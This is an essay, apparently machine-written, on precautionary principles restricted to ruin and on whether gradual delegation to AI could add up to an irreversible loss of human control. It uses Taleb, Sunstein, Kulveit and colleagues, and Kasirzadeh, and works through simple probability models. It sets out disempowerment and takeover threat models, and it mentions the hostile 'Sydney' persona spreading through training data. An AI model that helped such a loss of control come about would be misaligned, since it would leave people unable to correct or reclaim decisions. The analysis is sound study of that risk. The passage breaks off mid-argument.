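# Gradual Loss of Human Control and When Precaution Against Ruin Should Begin

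## Precaution against ruin and the gradual handover of decisions

A precautionary principle is a rule for acting against a possible harm before anyone has proved that it will happen. Such rules entered environmental policy in the 1970s, partly because people regretted cases where proof had come late. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as an early example. By the time researchers had established its link to lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

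Critics replied that a rule of this kind, read broadly, forbids almost everything. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, met the objection by confining the rule to ruin, meaning harm to a whole system from which the system cannot recover. For lesser harms, they would let people weigh harms against benefits as usual. The restriction is easy to apply to one dangerous act, such as releasing an organism that nobody can recall. It is much harder to apply to delegation, which means handing an AI system a task or decision that people used to handle, because delegation happens in many small steps, and people could undo most of them individually soon after taking them.

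### Harm, evidence and action

Versions of the principle differ a good deal, but most share three parts: a feared harm, a standard of evidence that the harm might occur, and an action to take once the evidence meets that standard. Steel, a philosopher of science who defends the principle in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls these parts the "tripod". The harm and the standard of evidence together form the trigger, the condition for requiring precautionary action.

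The strength of a precautionary principle depends on how its drafter fills in the three parts. The Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference, is mild. The Wingspread Statement, from a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists, goes further. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, a well-known paper by the legal scholar Sunstein (2003), attacks a still stronger version.

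| Version | Harm feared | Evidence required | Action demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Cost-effective measures, without delay on grounds of doubt |
| Wingspread Statement | Any threat to health or the environment | Some causal links may remain unproved | Precautionary measures; the activity's proponent bears the burden of proof |
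| Strong version in Sunstein | Any possible risk to health, safety or the environment | Speculative evidence above a minimal bar of plausibility | Stringent regulation, even at high cost |
| Taleb and colleagues | Ruin of a whole system | A suspicion, where near-certainty of safety is missing | No go-ahead until proponents show that the action is safe |

The economist Alan Randall, as summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states the precautionary principle as a rule with three thresholds. If an activity poses a threat graver than some level T, and the evidence for that threat is stronger than some level E, people should respond with a remedy stronger than some level R. Someone who lowers E to allow for weaker evidence will usually have to raise T or lower R to keep the rule tolerable. Ruin-restricted precaution, the view that precaution overrides cost-benefit analysis only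 where ruin is possible, sets T as high as possible in exchange for accepting very weak evidence and demanding very strong action.

### Why critics found broad versions paralysing

Sunstein concluded that when T and E are both low, the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Regulation creates risks of its own, so a rule that forbids an activity will often forbid regulating it too. Slow approval of new medicines protects patients from badly tested drugs but also withholds good drugs from people who need them. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal.

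In the arsenic dispute during the first year of the Bush administration, precaution gave reasons both to tighten the limit on arsenic in drinking water and to leave it alone. In the worst case, the existing American limit of 50 parts per billion might have caused more than a hundred deaths a year. A proposed limit of 10 would cost more than 200 million dollars a year and might save as few as five lives. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency pointed out that the expense of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close, and that their former customers had dug wells and were drinking worse water than before. According to Sunstein, people still find the precautionary principle helpful because they look at one risk at a time, usually a new or vivid one, and overlook the others.

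Weak versions avoid this problem because they hold only that a lack of proof is no excuse for inaction. Sunstein considers this a truism, but a useful one, because nearly a fifth of Americans in one survey had agreed that nobody should take costly steps on global warming until its seriousness was certain. Steel uses the term "dilemma objection" for the combined charge that the principle is trivial in its weak form and incoherent in its strong form.

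Raising E would exclude far-fetched fears, but Steel explains why this is not enough to repair the rule. Some precautions have harmful side effects for which the evidence is as good as the evidence for the original danger. In those cases, the rule recommends both taking the precaution and not taking it.

Raising T looks more promising. Most published versions already refer to severe harm, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in reply to Sunstein, and the harm from acting and the harm from not acting are seldom equal in size. But a restriction can also go too far. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed choosing the option with the best worst case, but only when the probabilities are unknown, the precaution sacrifices little that anyone cares about, and the alternatives may end in catastrophe. Steel objects that these decisions are so easy that nearly every rule gives the same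 answer, while real policy involves hard trade-offs. A defensible restriction therefore has to exclude the arsenic case and still give guidance when caution requires large sacrifices.

### The restriction to ruin

Taleb and colleagues take the idea of ruin from probability theory and insurance. A gambler can recover from losing part of a fortune but not from losing all of it, and a species cannot recover from extinction. They describe ruin as an absorbing barrier, which a fluctuating process can approach and retreat from any number of times. If the process touches the barrier, it stops permanently and loses any gains it would have made later.

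They argue for overriding cost-benefit analysis by defining harm as the total destruction over all the time it lasts. A harm that lasts forever is then infinite, and it remains infinite when multiplied by any probability above zero. Benefits are finite, so none can outweigh it. They add that small chances of ruin, taken often enough, make ruin all but certain. The multiplication is valid, but it requires the lost future to have infinite value. A reader who thinks that future is merely very valuable has to go back to estimating probabilities, although even a modest probability would then justify a great deal of caution.

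Taleb and colleagues require the harm to be systemic as well as permanent, meaning that it spreads through a connected whole instead of staying in one place. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic may die, which is permanent, but the mistake does not cause other people to make it, and humanity survives. This is their reply to the complaint that a cautious person could never cross the road. They also consider how the risk is distributed. In some domains, such as heart attacks, many small events make up the total, and no single day could account for most of a year's deaths. In others, such as pandemics and financial crashes, one event can outweigh all the rest together. Statisticians call these distributions fat-tailed. Taleb and colleagues apply the principle where exposure is systemic and the tails are fat. Elsewhere, they treat precaution as one consideration among several. For instance,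 there was a precautionary case against cigarettes long before the evidence was conclusive, but they would let people weigh such a case against other things.

Where ruin is possible, Taleb and colleagues reverse the usual burden of proof. An action's proponents must show, to near-certainty, that it is safe, and opponents need not show that it is dangerous. Regulators ordinarily learn from accidents, but after ruin it is too late to use what they learn. Taleb and colleagues argue that analysts can study beforehand how the parts of a system are connected and judge whether harm in one part could reach the rest. That requires no estimate of how likely the harm is.

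Limiting precaution to risks of ruin answers several of Sunstein's examples, but not all of them. With drug approval and arsenic limits, people may die whichever way officials decide, but the losses are bounded and officials can weigh them. If banning nuclear power makes extreme warming more likely, and extreme warming would be ruin, then both banning and allowing it meet the trigger for precaution, and Steel's point about evidence thresholds applies again with higher stakes. Taleb and colleagues offer a partial solution, which is to prefer removing a dangerous activity to adding a new intervention against it, since interventions have unforeseen effects of their own.

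Taleb and colleagues work through two cases, nuclear energy and genetically modified crops. A reactor accident can do enormous damage, but scientists have studied that damage at length, and it falls far short of global. People may therefore weigh costs against benefits and decide place by place when the amount of nuclear energy is small, but the precautionary principle applies when it is large. Taleb and colleagues say direct analysis should determine how small is small enough, provided the threats always remain local.

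Taleb and colleagues make no such allowance for genetically modified crops, whose risk they consider systemic even in small quantities. The crops spread beyond farmers' fields and cross with wild plants, after which nobody can separate the two. Farmers also grow them as monocultures over huge areas (in 2014 they made up almost 90% of American corn and 94% of soybeans), so one hidden flaw could affect much of the food supply at once. Whether the risk is systemic is open to dispute. Sunstein counts cheaper and healthier food among the benefits that a ban would forfeit, and observes that many people expect deaths if modification is not allowed. Taleb and colleagues compare arguing for modified crops as a remedy for famine to urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty.

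Whoever is right about crops, the difference between modified crops and nuclear power is directly relevant to delegation. The feared property of modified crops is present from the first seed, whereas that of nuclear power depends on how much is used. Somewhere between a little and a lot, its use stops being a matter of ordinary risk management and starts to carry a risk of ruin, though no single power station need cause that change.

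Taleb and colleagues are generally relaxed about small shocks. They think progress has usually come from piecemeal tinkering, and they argue that small harms seldom accumulate. A coffee cup on a table survives many minor earthquakes, though one large earthquake would break it. If each tremor did a little lasting damage, the cup would have crumbled long ago. Impacts below a system's threshold of recovery, they write, "do not accumulate for systems that retain their structure". The argument therefore does not cover a system whose structure is changing. They seem aware of this gap, because two sentences later they advise care about actions that look small and local but have systemic consequences. They do not say how to tell which actions those are.

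### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a process that would fall into this gap. They argue that people could lose control of their civilisation through ordinary decisions to use AI where it does the job better, with no seizure of power. Most earlier writing on AI catastrophe dealt with deliberate misuse, or with an AI system that deceives its makers and then seizes power.

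The argument has six claims. The first is that large societal systems such as economies and governments mostly produce what people want, but nothing in their nature guarantees it. The second is that people keep them that way by two means. One is explicit, for example voting or choosing what to buy. The other is implicit, in that the systems need human work and thought to run. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit means is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it missing. The third claim follows from the first two. If AI systems supply the work and thought, both means weaken, and what the societal systems produce may drift away from what people want.

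The economy depends on people as workers and consumers. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of output for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. Most people have money to spend because someone needs their work. If AI took over that work, the money would by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want.

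The nearest existing parallel for the state is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and hardly needs to tax its citizens. Its government can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and it depends less on everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar where a government draws its revenue from the profits of AI firms. They add that even dictatorships have so far needed human police and soldiers, who can refuse orders, and that automated security forces would remove this check.

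Culture is the least familiar of the three. Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on, and a custom that badly harmed those people tended to die out with their communities. AI systems can now produce and pass on cultural material themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, a model from a different company. Kulveit and colleagues grant that the harm was slight, but point out that the pattern spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

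The fourth claim is that societal systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and that AI will pursue those rewards more effectively. Recommendation algorithms have made online content more addictive, and more capable systems could find human weaknesses faster. The fifth claim is that trouble in one system makes the others worse. Suppose that AI takes most jobs and the government responds by sharing out the proceeds. Citizens are fed, but they depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. The payments meant to make up for their lost economic power leave them with less political power and give the state leverage over them.

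The sixth claim is that if the systems drift far enough, and drift together, people become unable to command resources or influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative form of this loss, in which people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks towards zero, from an absolute form, in which they struggle to feed themselves in an economy built around other purposes. They regard the permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe in itself and think extinction could plausibly follow.

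The case rests on mechanisms and historical parallels, and the parallels support some parts of it better than others. Rentier states are decent evidence that governments grow less responsive as they need their citizens less, but poor evidence that the change is permanent. Those states still have human officials and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves name uprisings and coups as a standing check on autocrats. The claim of irreversibility depends on the further premise that AI could replace people in nearly every role at once. That premise has attracted criticism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the scenario together with a related one from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which damage from AI accumulates until some event triggers collapse, and finds that both assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. A long stall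 in AI progress would weaken the argument, but there has been none since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. By October 2026 the scenario had reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

### The trigger problem

The end state that Kulveit and colleagues describe fits the definition of ruin in Taleb and colleagues because it would be global, it would spread from one system to the next, and nobody could reverse it. The steps towards it look quite different. CBS News imagines a hammer manufacturer whose owner finds that robots make hammers faster than the staff do and that AI agents can run the business side. Adopting both would not threaten civilisation, and the owner could rehire the workers in the first months. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, makes the same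 point about delegation in general. Each handover may make perfect sense, but thousands or millions of them can add up to a state in which no human is really deciding anything. Boudreaux warns that there may be no clear moment when control is lost, and that the loss might feel like relief.

The nuclear case suggests working out how much delegation is still small enough. Nobody has done that analysis. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question the thresholds or tipping points at which human influence becomes "critically compromised". They also say that people may be unable to recognise some of the harms in advance. Limiting AI early, without an answer, means giving up some of what it could provide, and, as they point out, the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it.

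This dilemma is the trigger problem. It is hard to set the trigger for precaution early enough to prevent ruin but not so early that precaution covers almost everything.

1. Ruin-restricted precaution requires action only against something that could bring ruin.
2. If people lost their influence over the economy, culture and the state, and could never regain it, that loss would be ruin.
3. Such a loss could come about through a long series of reversible steps of delegation, none of which could bring ruin by itself.
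4. Anyone who applies the trigger to each step by itself will therefore find no reason to act before the point of no return, the first state from which people can no longer undo the whole series.
5. To require action sooner, the trigger would have to cover steps that could not bring ruin by themselves.
6. Almost every use of AI in place of a person is a step of that kind, and many such uses are valuable.
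7. A principle that overrides costs and benefits for steps of that kind has given up the restriction that protected it from the charge of paralysis.
8. Ruin-restricted precaution therefore either begins too late to prevent a gradual ruin or ceases to be restricted to ruin.

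## Whether the ruin test applies to a step, a series or a condition

People can apply the ruin test to a single act, a whole course of action, or the condition they have reached. The argument that precaution limited to risks of ruin begins too late assumes that they apply the test to one step at a time.

- On the *step reading*, an act risks ruin if performing it could bring ruin about.
- On the *series reading*, a course of action risks ruin if following it through could bring ruin about, even if no act within it could do so alone.
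- On the *condition reading*, a state of affairs risks ruin if people in it have lost the ability to recover, or if some ordinary further event could take that ability away.

Taleb and colleagues do not say whether the ruin test applies to a step, a series or a condition. They write of an "action or policy" with a suspected risk of severe harm, which covers both single acts and long courses of action. They object to the act of releasing genetically modified crops, because even a small release may spread and become impossible to recall. With nuclear power they judge a condition, since they accept a small amount in the world but worry about a large one.

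The mathematics behind the ruin test best fits the reading that applies the test to a condition. An absorbing barrier is a state that a process can reach but not leave, and no kind of move is absorbing in itself. For example, a gambler's risk of going broke on a one-pound coin toss depends on how much money he has. The risk is zero if he has fifty pounds and one half if he has only one.

### One handover under each reading

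Suppose a tax authority lets an AI system decide appeals against small fines, a job that forty officials used to do. If the ruin test applies to each step separately, this handover carries no risk of ruin, because the authority can give the appeals back to the officials within a month if the system does badly.

Now suppose that the government has a standing policy of handing over any decision that an AI system can make more cheaply. The handover of appeals is then one of several thousand, and by the end no official decides anything. On the series reading, the policy risks ruin, and the handover of appeals is objectionable as part of it. On the condition reading, the verdict depends on when the handover happens, even if the software and the staff are the same. In the first year, plenty of officials elsewhere could take the work back, but by the twentieth, these forty officials may be the last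 people in government who know how to weigh an appeal.

The step reading also depends on how people divide up their actions. A minister could sign one order that transfers every government decision to AI systems, or several thousand orders that transfer one decision each. The single order might well risk ruin and none of the small ones seems to, yet both approaches transfer the same decisions. Setting a numerical threshold does not help. Suppose a regulator ignores any chance of ruin below one in a thousand, and a plan carries a chance of one in ten. If the plan's promoters split it into a thousand orders that each add one chance in ten thousand, every order passes.

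A regulator who drops the threshold altogether faces the opposite problem, because almost any act has some chance of ending terribly. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines someone helping a stranger across a road. The delay changes which people are later born, which leads a century later to a permanent world dictatorship. If a catastrophe is any event that brings about such a loss, then helping the stranger was a catastrophe. Greaves finds this verdict a little strange, though perhaps tolerable, and notes that requiring a robust or predictable causal link could avoid it. Taleb and colleagues address a similar worry, that scratching one's nose might end life on earth through a butterfly effect. They answer that the earth has survived trillions of small disturbances, so one more is no cause for precaution. This reasoning holds for small everyday acts, but it cannot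 exempt delegation to AI from precaution, because delegation has no such record.

Someone who uses the step reading must also decide whether to judge each step alone or as part of the series. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, the philosophers Tenenbaum and Raffman describe Barry, a man with chronic back pain. Trustworthy experimenters offer him $100,000 to take one injection that will worsen the pain by an amount too small for him to notice. Barry may reasonably accept, although he knows that enough injections would leave him in such pain that he would return all the money to undo them. Tenenbaum and Raffman use the example to address a puzzle about a person who keeps accepting tiny increases in pain for money. They hold that any solution must let a reasonable person take such an offer in isolation but require that person to stop somewhere in a series.

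The tax authority's handover resembles Barry's injection if no other handovers follow. But if thousands follow, an official who judges it alone has left out the most important fact about it, which is that it belongs to a series.

### Whether ruin needs a decisive event

The step reading comes naturally to people who picture ruin as something that happens on a particular day. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines existential risks as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction or through getting locked into a failed world with no way back. His opening example is the near-launch of a nuclear torpedo from a Soviet submarine, a step to which anyone on board could have applied the ruin test. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the captain ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On any of the other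 three submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough to launch, but this one happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes a passage in which Ord takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in sum. "Decisive" can mean sudden, or it can mean only that the outcome was open before the event and settled after it. In the second sense, a gradual loss of control also has a decisive moment, the point of no return, though people might not notice it. Ord does not treat every such risk as sudden. *The Precipice* describes climate change as a gradual, continuous process made up of small effects from everyone's choices. But Ord expected the newer threats, including AI, to look more like nuclear weapons, with sudden breakthroughs and few actors.

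Kasirzadeh disputes this picture of AI and sets out two hypotheses. According to the decisive hypothesis, the risk comes from abrupt, large-scale events that cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. The usual example is a superintelligent system that harms everyone by pursuing a badly chosen goal. According to the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

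Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Fabricated videos have polluted public information, criminals break into household devices, mass surveillance has worn down trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack strikes power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and people who no longer believe official statements do not cooperate with repairs. Regional conflicts grow into wars. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries along the way, so severity sometimes falls even though it rises overall, and many of the individual disruptions could therefore be reversible.

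Kasirzadeh argues that a modest shock can bring down a society that has become fragile enough. The same cyberattack on a society with sound institutions and spare capacity might do damage that people could repair in a year. If the ruin test applies to a single step, it identifies the attack as the act that risks ruin. A government that guarded only against such acts would prepare for the attack and neglect the fragility that made it ruinous.

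Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more tightly connected. Kasirzadeh's example is COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm now spreads quickly, but weaker evidence that the harm would last, since trade and daily life largely resumed.

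Kulveit and colleagues describe a catastrophe that needs no triggering event. In their account, the catastrophe is the permanent loss of human influence, which could be complete while the electricity stays on and the shops are full. If they are right, someone who waits for a collapse as the sign of ruin could wait indefinitely. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) adopt Kasirzadeh's division and classify several slow processes as accumulative, including the concentration of power and "enfeeblement", in which people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves. They observe that such risks do not require any single AI system to behave badly, and that responsibility for them is diffuse. Investigators might therefore find that ruin came from ordinary purchases and not from any single ruinous act.

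Most of the definitions of existential catastrophe that Greaves surveys concern events, but one instead compares the expected value of humanity's future at two times. Expected value is the average of the values that the future might have, weighted by how likely each is. Under this definition, an existential catastrophe occurs between the two times if the expected value falls by a large fraction of its earlier level. Greaves suggests that either 50% or 90% would be a reasonable fraction.

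Suppose that a catastrophe means losing at least 50% of the value of humanity's prospects, and that this value falls by 5% a year. About 51% of the original value remains after thirteen years, and about 49% after fourteen. The fourteen years together are then a catastrophe, although no single year is. An observer who compared each year only with the year before would never record a catastrophe, however long the decline lasted. The series and condition readings both avoid this mistake if people keep comparing the present with a fixed starting point.

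Greaves's definition relies on objective chances, so a loss can occur before anyone discovers it. Greaves admits it is hard to say which science should supply those chances. For a gradual loss of control, many would have to come from economics and political science, and neither has evidence from a society that does not need human work.

### Small chances taken many times

If ruin can come from many small steps, there are two ways for it to do so. In repeated-exposure ruin, each step carries its own small chance of disaster. Call that chance *p*, and suppose that it is the same every time and that the trials are independent. The chance of surviving one trial is 1 − *p*, and the chance of surviving *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of ruin by the *n*th trial is therefore

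1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Taleb and colleagues use the example of a one in ten thousand risk of ruin per trial. The chance of ruin is 9.5% after 1,000 trials, passes one half after about 6,900 and reaches 99% after about 46,000. They point out that people go wrong by treating each exposure as a one-off. If the benefit justifies the risk today, an equal benefit will justify it tomorrow, and the exposures accumulate. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as though it were inevitable.

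This conclusion assumes that the exposures never stop and that the chance of ruin does not shrink too quickly. A society that takes the one-in-ten-thousand risk a hundred times and then stops has run a total risk of about 1%. If the first trial instead carries a 1% chance of ruin and the chance halves with each later trial, the chances add up to less than 2% however long the series runs. The probability of ruin cannot exceed that sum, so a society can keep taking these risks forever and will probably survive.

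Ruin is certain in the long run if the chances of ruin on each trial, given survival so far, add up to infinity. If they add up to a finite number and no trial is certain to be fatal, it remains possible to survive indefinitely. Chances that decline can still add up to infinity. For example, the sum of 1%, a half of 1%, a third of 1%, a quarter of 1% and so on grows without limit, so ruin is mathematically certain. But it would take about 7 × 10²⁹ trials for the chance of ruin to reach one half, so knowing that ruin is certain in the long run can be useless as a guide to policy.

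Ord applies similar reasoning to humanity's future, putting existential risk at around one in a hundred for the twentieth century and around one in six for the present one. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, ruin would become more likely than not within four centuries. Ord calls such a level unsustainable and expects humanity either to reduce it or to destroy itself. This conclusion is more careful than calling ruin inevitable, because it allows for the risk to fall. Ord also thinks the risk will rise if human wisdom fails to keep up with human power.

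When *p* is fixed, a society that has survived 5,000 trials faces the same danger on the next one as it did on the first. The step reading works tolerably well here because every act carries a chance of ruin, and the series reading is useful for adding up those chances. The condition reading leaves little to measure, because conditions stay the same until ruin occurs.

### Small changes that use up a distance

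Cumulative ruin has a different structure. Each step brings people closer to a limit, and the uncertainty is about where the limit lies. In a simple model, there are 100 possible steps and the limit is equally likely to lie at any of them. Suppose that crossing it would be visible at once. Someone about to take step *k* then knows that the *k* − 1 earlier steps were safe. That leaves 101 − *k* places where the limit could be, all equally likely, and the next step is one of them. The chance that step *k* crosses the limit, given safety so far, is

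1 / (101 − *k*).

The chance that a step is fatal, if all earlier steps were safe, is 1% at the first step, 2% at the 51st and 10% at the 91st. If people reach the 100th step safely, that step is certain to be fatal.

The two structures correspond to two ways of playing Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver. A player who spins the cylinder before every pull has a one in six chance of dying each time. If the player spins only once, the chance rises from one in six to one in five, then one in four, until the sixth pull is certain to kill. Taleb and colleagues warn that surviving a round is no evidence that the game is safe. For the player who spins only once, each round survived makes the next more dangerous.

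If people can't tell when they cross the limit, fifty uneventful steps give them no evidence about whether they have already crossed it. Suppose the limit is equally likely to be at any of 100 steps. As they take the 51st, there is a 50% chance that they crossed it earlier, a 1% chance that this step crosses it, and a 49% chance that a later one will.

| Next step | Repeated exposure at a fixed 1% | Cumulative, crossing visible | Cumulative, crossing hidden | Chance that a hidden limit is already behind |
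|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 51st | 1% | 2% | 1% | 50% |
| 91st | 1% | 10% | 1% | 90% |
| 100th | 1% | 100% | 1% | 99% |

Someone who looks only at the risk added by the next step cannot distinguish a fixed 1% gamble from an approach to a hidden limit, because that risk is 1% every time in both cases. The growing danger appears only in the last column, which describes a condition.

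The same table shows why a threshold on the next step's risk is a poor trigger for precaution. Suppose precaution begins when that risk reaches 5%. If crossing the limit would be visible, precaution begins at the 81st step, but at the outset there was an 80% chance that the limit would come before then. If crossing it would be hidden, the next step's risk never reaches 5%, so precaution never begins.

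The model is deliberately simple, and its result depends on the assumption that a limit exists. Suppose people instead give a 50% chance that there is no limit and spread the other 50% evenly over the 100 steps. If a crossing would be visible, the risk of the next step then rises only from 0.5% to just under 1% over the series. After 90 safe steps, they should be about 91% confident that there is no limit. An optimist about delegation can therefore take some reassurance from a good record, but only if a crossing would have been visible. The model also puts the limit at one exact step, and some philosophers would deny that a gradual change has a last safe step.

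### Two hypotheses about smoking

Tenenbaum and Raffman give two hypotheses about how smoking causes cancer that help distinguish the two structures. They suppose these for a philosophical argument and do not claim that either is medically correct. On the "incremental hypothesis", smoke damages the lungs cumulatively. Each cigarette adds only a little damage and no single one causes cancer, but a person who keeps smoking will almost certainly get cancer eventually. On the "stochastic hypothesis", each cigarette has a low probability of causing a dangerous mutation in a cell, and many years of smoking bring the total probability close to 1.

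Heavy smokers have the same outcome under both hypotheses, but their past smoking matters in different ways. Under the stochastic hypothesis, someone who has smoked for twenty years and been lucky may have no relevant mutation and be no worse off than someone who never smoked. Under the incremental hypothesis, the smoker's lungs already have twenty years of damage, regardless of luck.

The hypotheses also support different advice. Tenenbaum and Raffman point out that, on the stochastic hypothesis, the smoker weighs the same pleasure against the same small chance of cancer every time. If the smoker's preferences do not change, the standard theory of rational choice permits only always smoking or never smoking, and gives no reason to smoke for a while and then stop. They think this is a fault in the theory, since smoking a few cigarettes and then quitting seems perfectly sensible. On the incremental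 hypothesis, even the standard theory can allow a tipping point, because the expected harm from another cigarette can depend on how many came before.

If each step of delegation carried only a fixed risk, independent of the other steps, the case for precaution would be as strong at the first step as at the last. Beginning precaution partway through makes sense if earlier steps change the effects of later ones.

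The structures can also combine. In Kasirzadeh's story, disruptions accumulate like damage to the lungs, while the final shock arrives partly by chance. The accumulated damage makes any given shock more likely to be fatal. Suppose the probability that a shock is fatal starts at one in ten thousand and rises by one in ten thousand with every shock. The total chance of ruin then passes one half after about 120 shocks, compared with about 6,900 if the probability stayed fixed. A society that measured the danger at the beginning and assumed it would stay the same would greatly overestimate how long it had.

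### The coffee cup

Taleb and colleagues think that small chances of ruin accumulate but small impacts do not. These views are consistent, but they mean that Taleb and colleagues accept that repeated exposure to a small risk can end in ruin, and largely dismiss ruin from small harms adding up. Their main argument for dismissing it is that a coffee cup survives countless small tremors intact.

Taleb and colleagues extend the argument to everything fragile that has survived, which they say responds to harm non-linearly. A person who falls ten metres is injured more than ten times as badly as one who falls one metre, and a big stone does more harm than the same weight of pebbles thrown one after another.

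Non-linearity alone does not establish the conclusion. Suppose that damage grows with the square of a shock's size, which is a strongly non-linear response. A shock one hundredth as large then does one ten-thousandth of the damage, but ten thousand such shocks still do as much damage as the large one unless something repairs the harm in between. The cup survives because a weak tremor does it no lasting harm. The argument therefore depends on complete recovery and has little to do with the shape of the curve. The same is true of painkillers, another of the paper's examples. Many small doses are harmless if the body clears each one before the next arrives, but taking them all in one evening may still cause an overdose.

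Small impacts can also add up without damaging the thing they affect. If each tremor moves the cup one millimetre towards the edge of the table, a cup that starts twenty centimetres away will reach the edge after two hundred tremors. It stays intact throughout, and a person could push it back after any tremor. An inspector who checked only for cracks would miss the danger, but one who measured the distance to the edge would see it coming, because the cup's position is part of its condition.

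The argument from survival is also limited to the kinds of shock that a system has already been through. Societies have survived the loss of particular trades and skills many times, but, as Kulveit and colleagues stress, they have no experience of doing without human work and thought in general. Taleb and colleagues apply this standard to new technologies, saying that a change to a whole system needs a very long history before the absence of harm counts for much.

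Tremors also have no common direction, whereas handovers tend to push the same way because similar savings motivate them all. This difference matters because many small events are safe in total only if they roughly cancel out. Taleb and colleagues exclude from their principle systemic exposure with thin tails, where no single event can dominate the total, and call it "safe but calculated risks". Delegation may not qualify for this exclusion, even when each step is small.

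A shared direction can have a large effect even when it is hard to see in any one step. Suppose that each handover moves a society one unit closer to a limit on average, but chance adds or subtracts about ten units each time. After 10,000 independent steps, the trend has moved the society 10,000 units, while the random part typically comes to about 1,000, because it grows only with the square root of the number of steps. If the limit lies within the distance covered, the society reaches it even though the tails are thin throughout.

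The coffee cup example shows that handovers do not accumulate when people recover fully from each one before the next. A firm that gives its payroll to an AI system but keeps enough practised staff to run it by hand has lost no control over it. The example cannot show whether most delegation is like this, which depends on how fast people recover compared with how fast they delegate.

### The reading that gradual delegation calls for

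The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe is mainly cumulative, with each handover to AI making human work and thought a little less necessary. Some handovers, such as giving an AI system control of nuclear weapons, also carry their own risk of disaster, so it makes sense to apply the ruin test to each of those individually. But if people judge handovers like the tax appeals one at a time, they will find no reason to stop any of them.

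The series reading identifies the danger, but it is awkward to act on because nobody chooses the whole series. Thousands of firms and offices each choose a step or two. The same early steps can also begin a harmless series, since a country that hands over ten tasks may stop there. Tenenbaum and Raffman note that writing a book takes many moments of work, yet skipping any one of them would not have prevented the book. In the same way, a firm could truthfully say that its own handover made no difference to whether people lost control.

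The condition reading needs no such chooser. Its verdict also does not depend on how people divide up their acts, since the same handovers leave a society in the same condition whether ministers made them through one order or a thousand. Because that condition changes as handovers accumulate, it can in principle mark where precaution should begin. The reading also weakens the charge that precaution must either come too late or cover almost everything. The feared harm is still nothing less than ruin, and the rule covers ordinary handovers only where a society is close to losing the ability to take decisions back. Elsewhere, people may weigh them as usual. Someone has to choose the safety margin that determines when a society is too close.

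If the ruin test applies to a condition, precaution restricted to ruin is harder to put into practice. Analysts need to study whether harm can spread, as Taleb and colleagues propose, but they also need some idea of how far away the limit is and how quickly society is approaching it. Taleb and colleagues already accept a similar need for nuclear power, but delegation to AI would extend this exception to much of the economy.

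The assumption that ruin is infinitely bad must also be dropped, at least in its original form. In the model with 100 steps, even the first has a 1% chance of crossing the limit. If ruin is infinitely bad, that chance outweighs any benefit, so even the first step is ruled out. A defender of the assumption could reply that early steps add no chance of ruin, but that is hard to know when nobody has located the limit. It is more plausible to treat ruin as enormously bad but finite. A society far from the limit can then weigh the benefits and drawbacks of a step, with precaution taking priority as it gets closer.

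The burden of proof, which Taleb and colleagues put on an action's proponents, is also harder to assign. The tax authority can reasonably be asked to show that its appeals system works and that the forty officials could resume the job. Neither it nor any other applicant can show that the country as a whole could still take its decisions back. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. Such a network could measure this country-wide condition. It would also need the authority to refuse a handover that is harmless in itself, on the grounds that too many others came before it.

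## How steps that can each be undone add up to a loss that cannot

If people can undo every step of delegation, it seems that they can undo all of it. They could take back the latest task, then the one before, and carry on until they were back where they started. This is the walk-back argument:

1. People can undo each step soon after they take it.
2. Undoing the latest step puts them back in the position they held just before it.
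3. From that position they can undo the step before, and so on.
4. They can therefore undo the whole series, however long it is.

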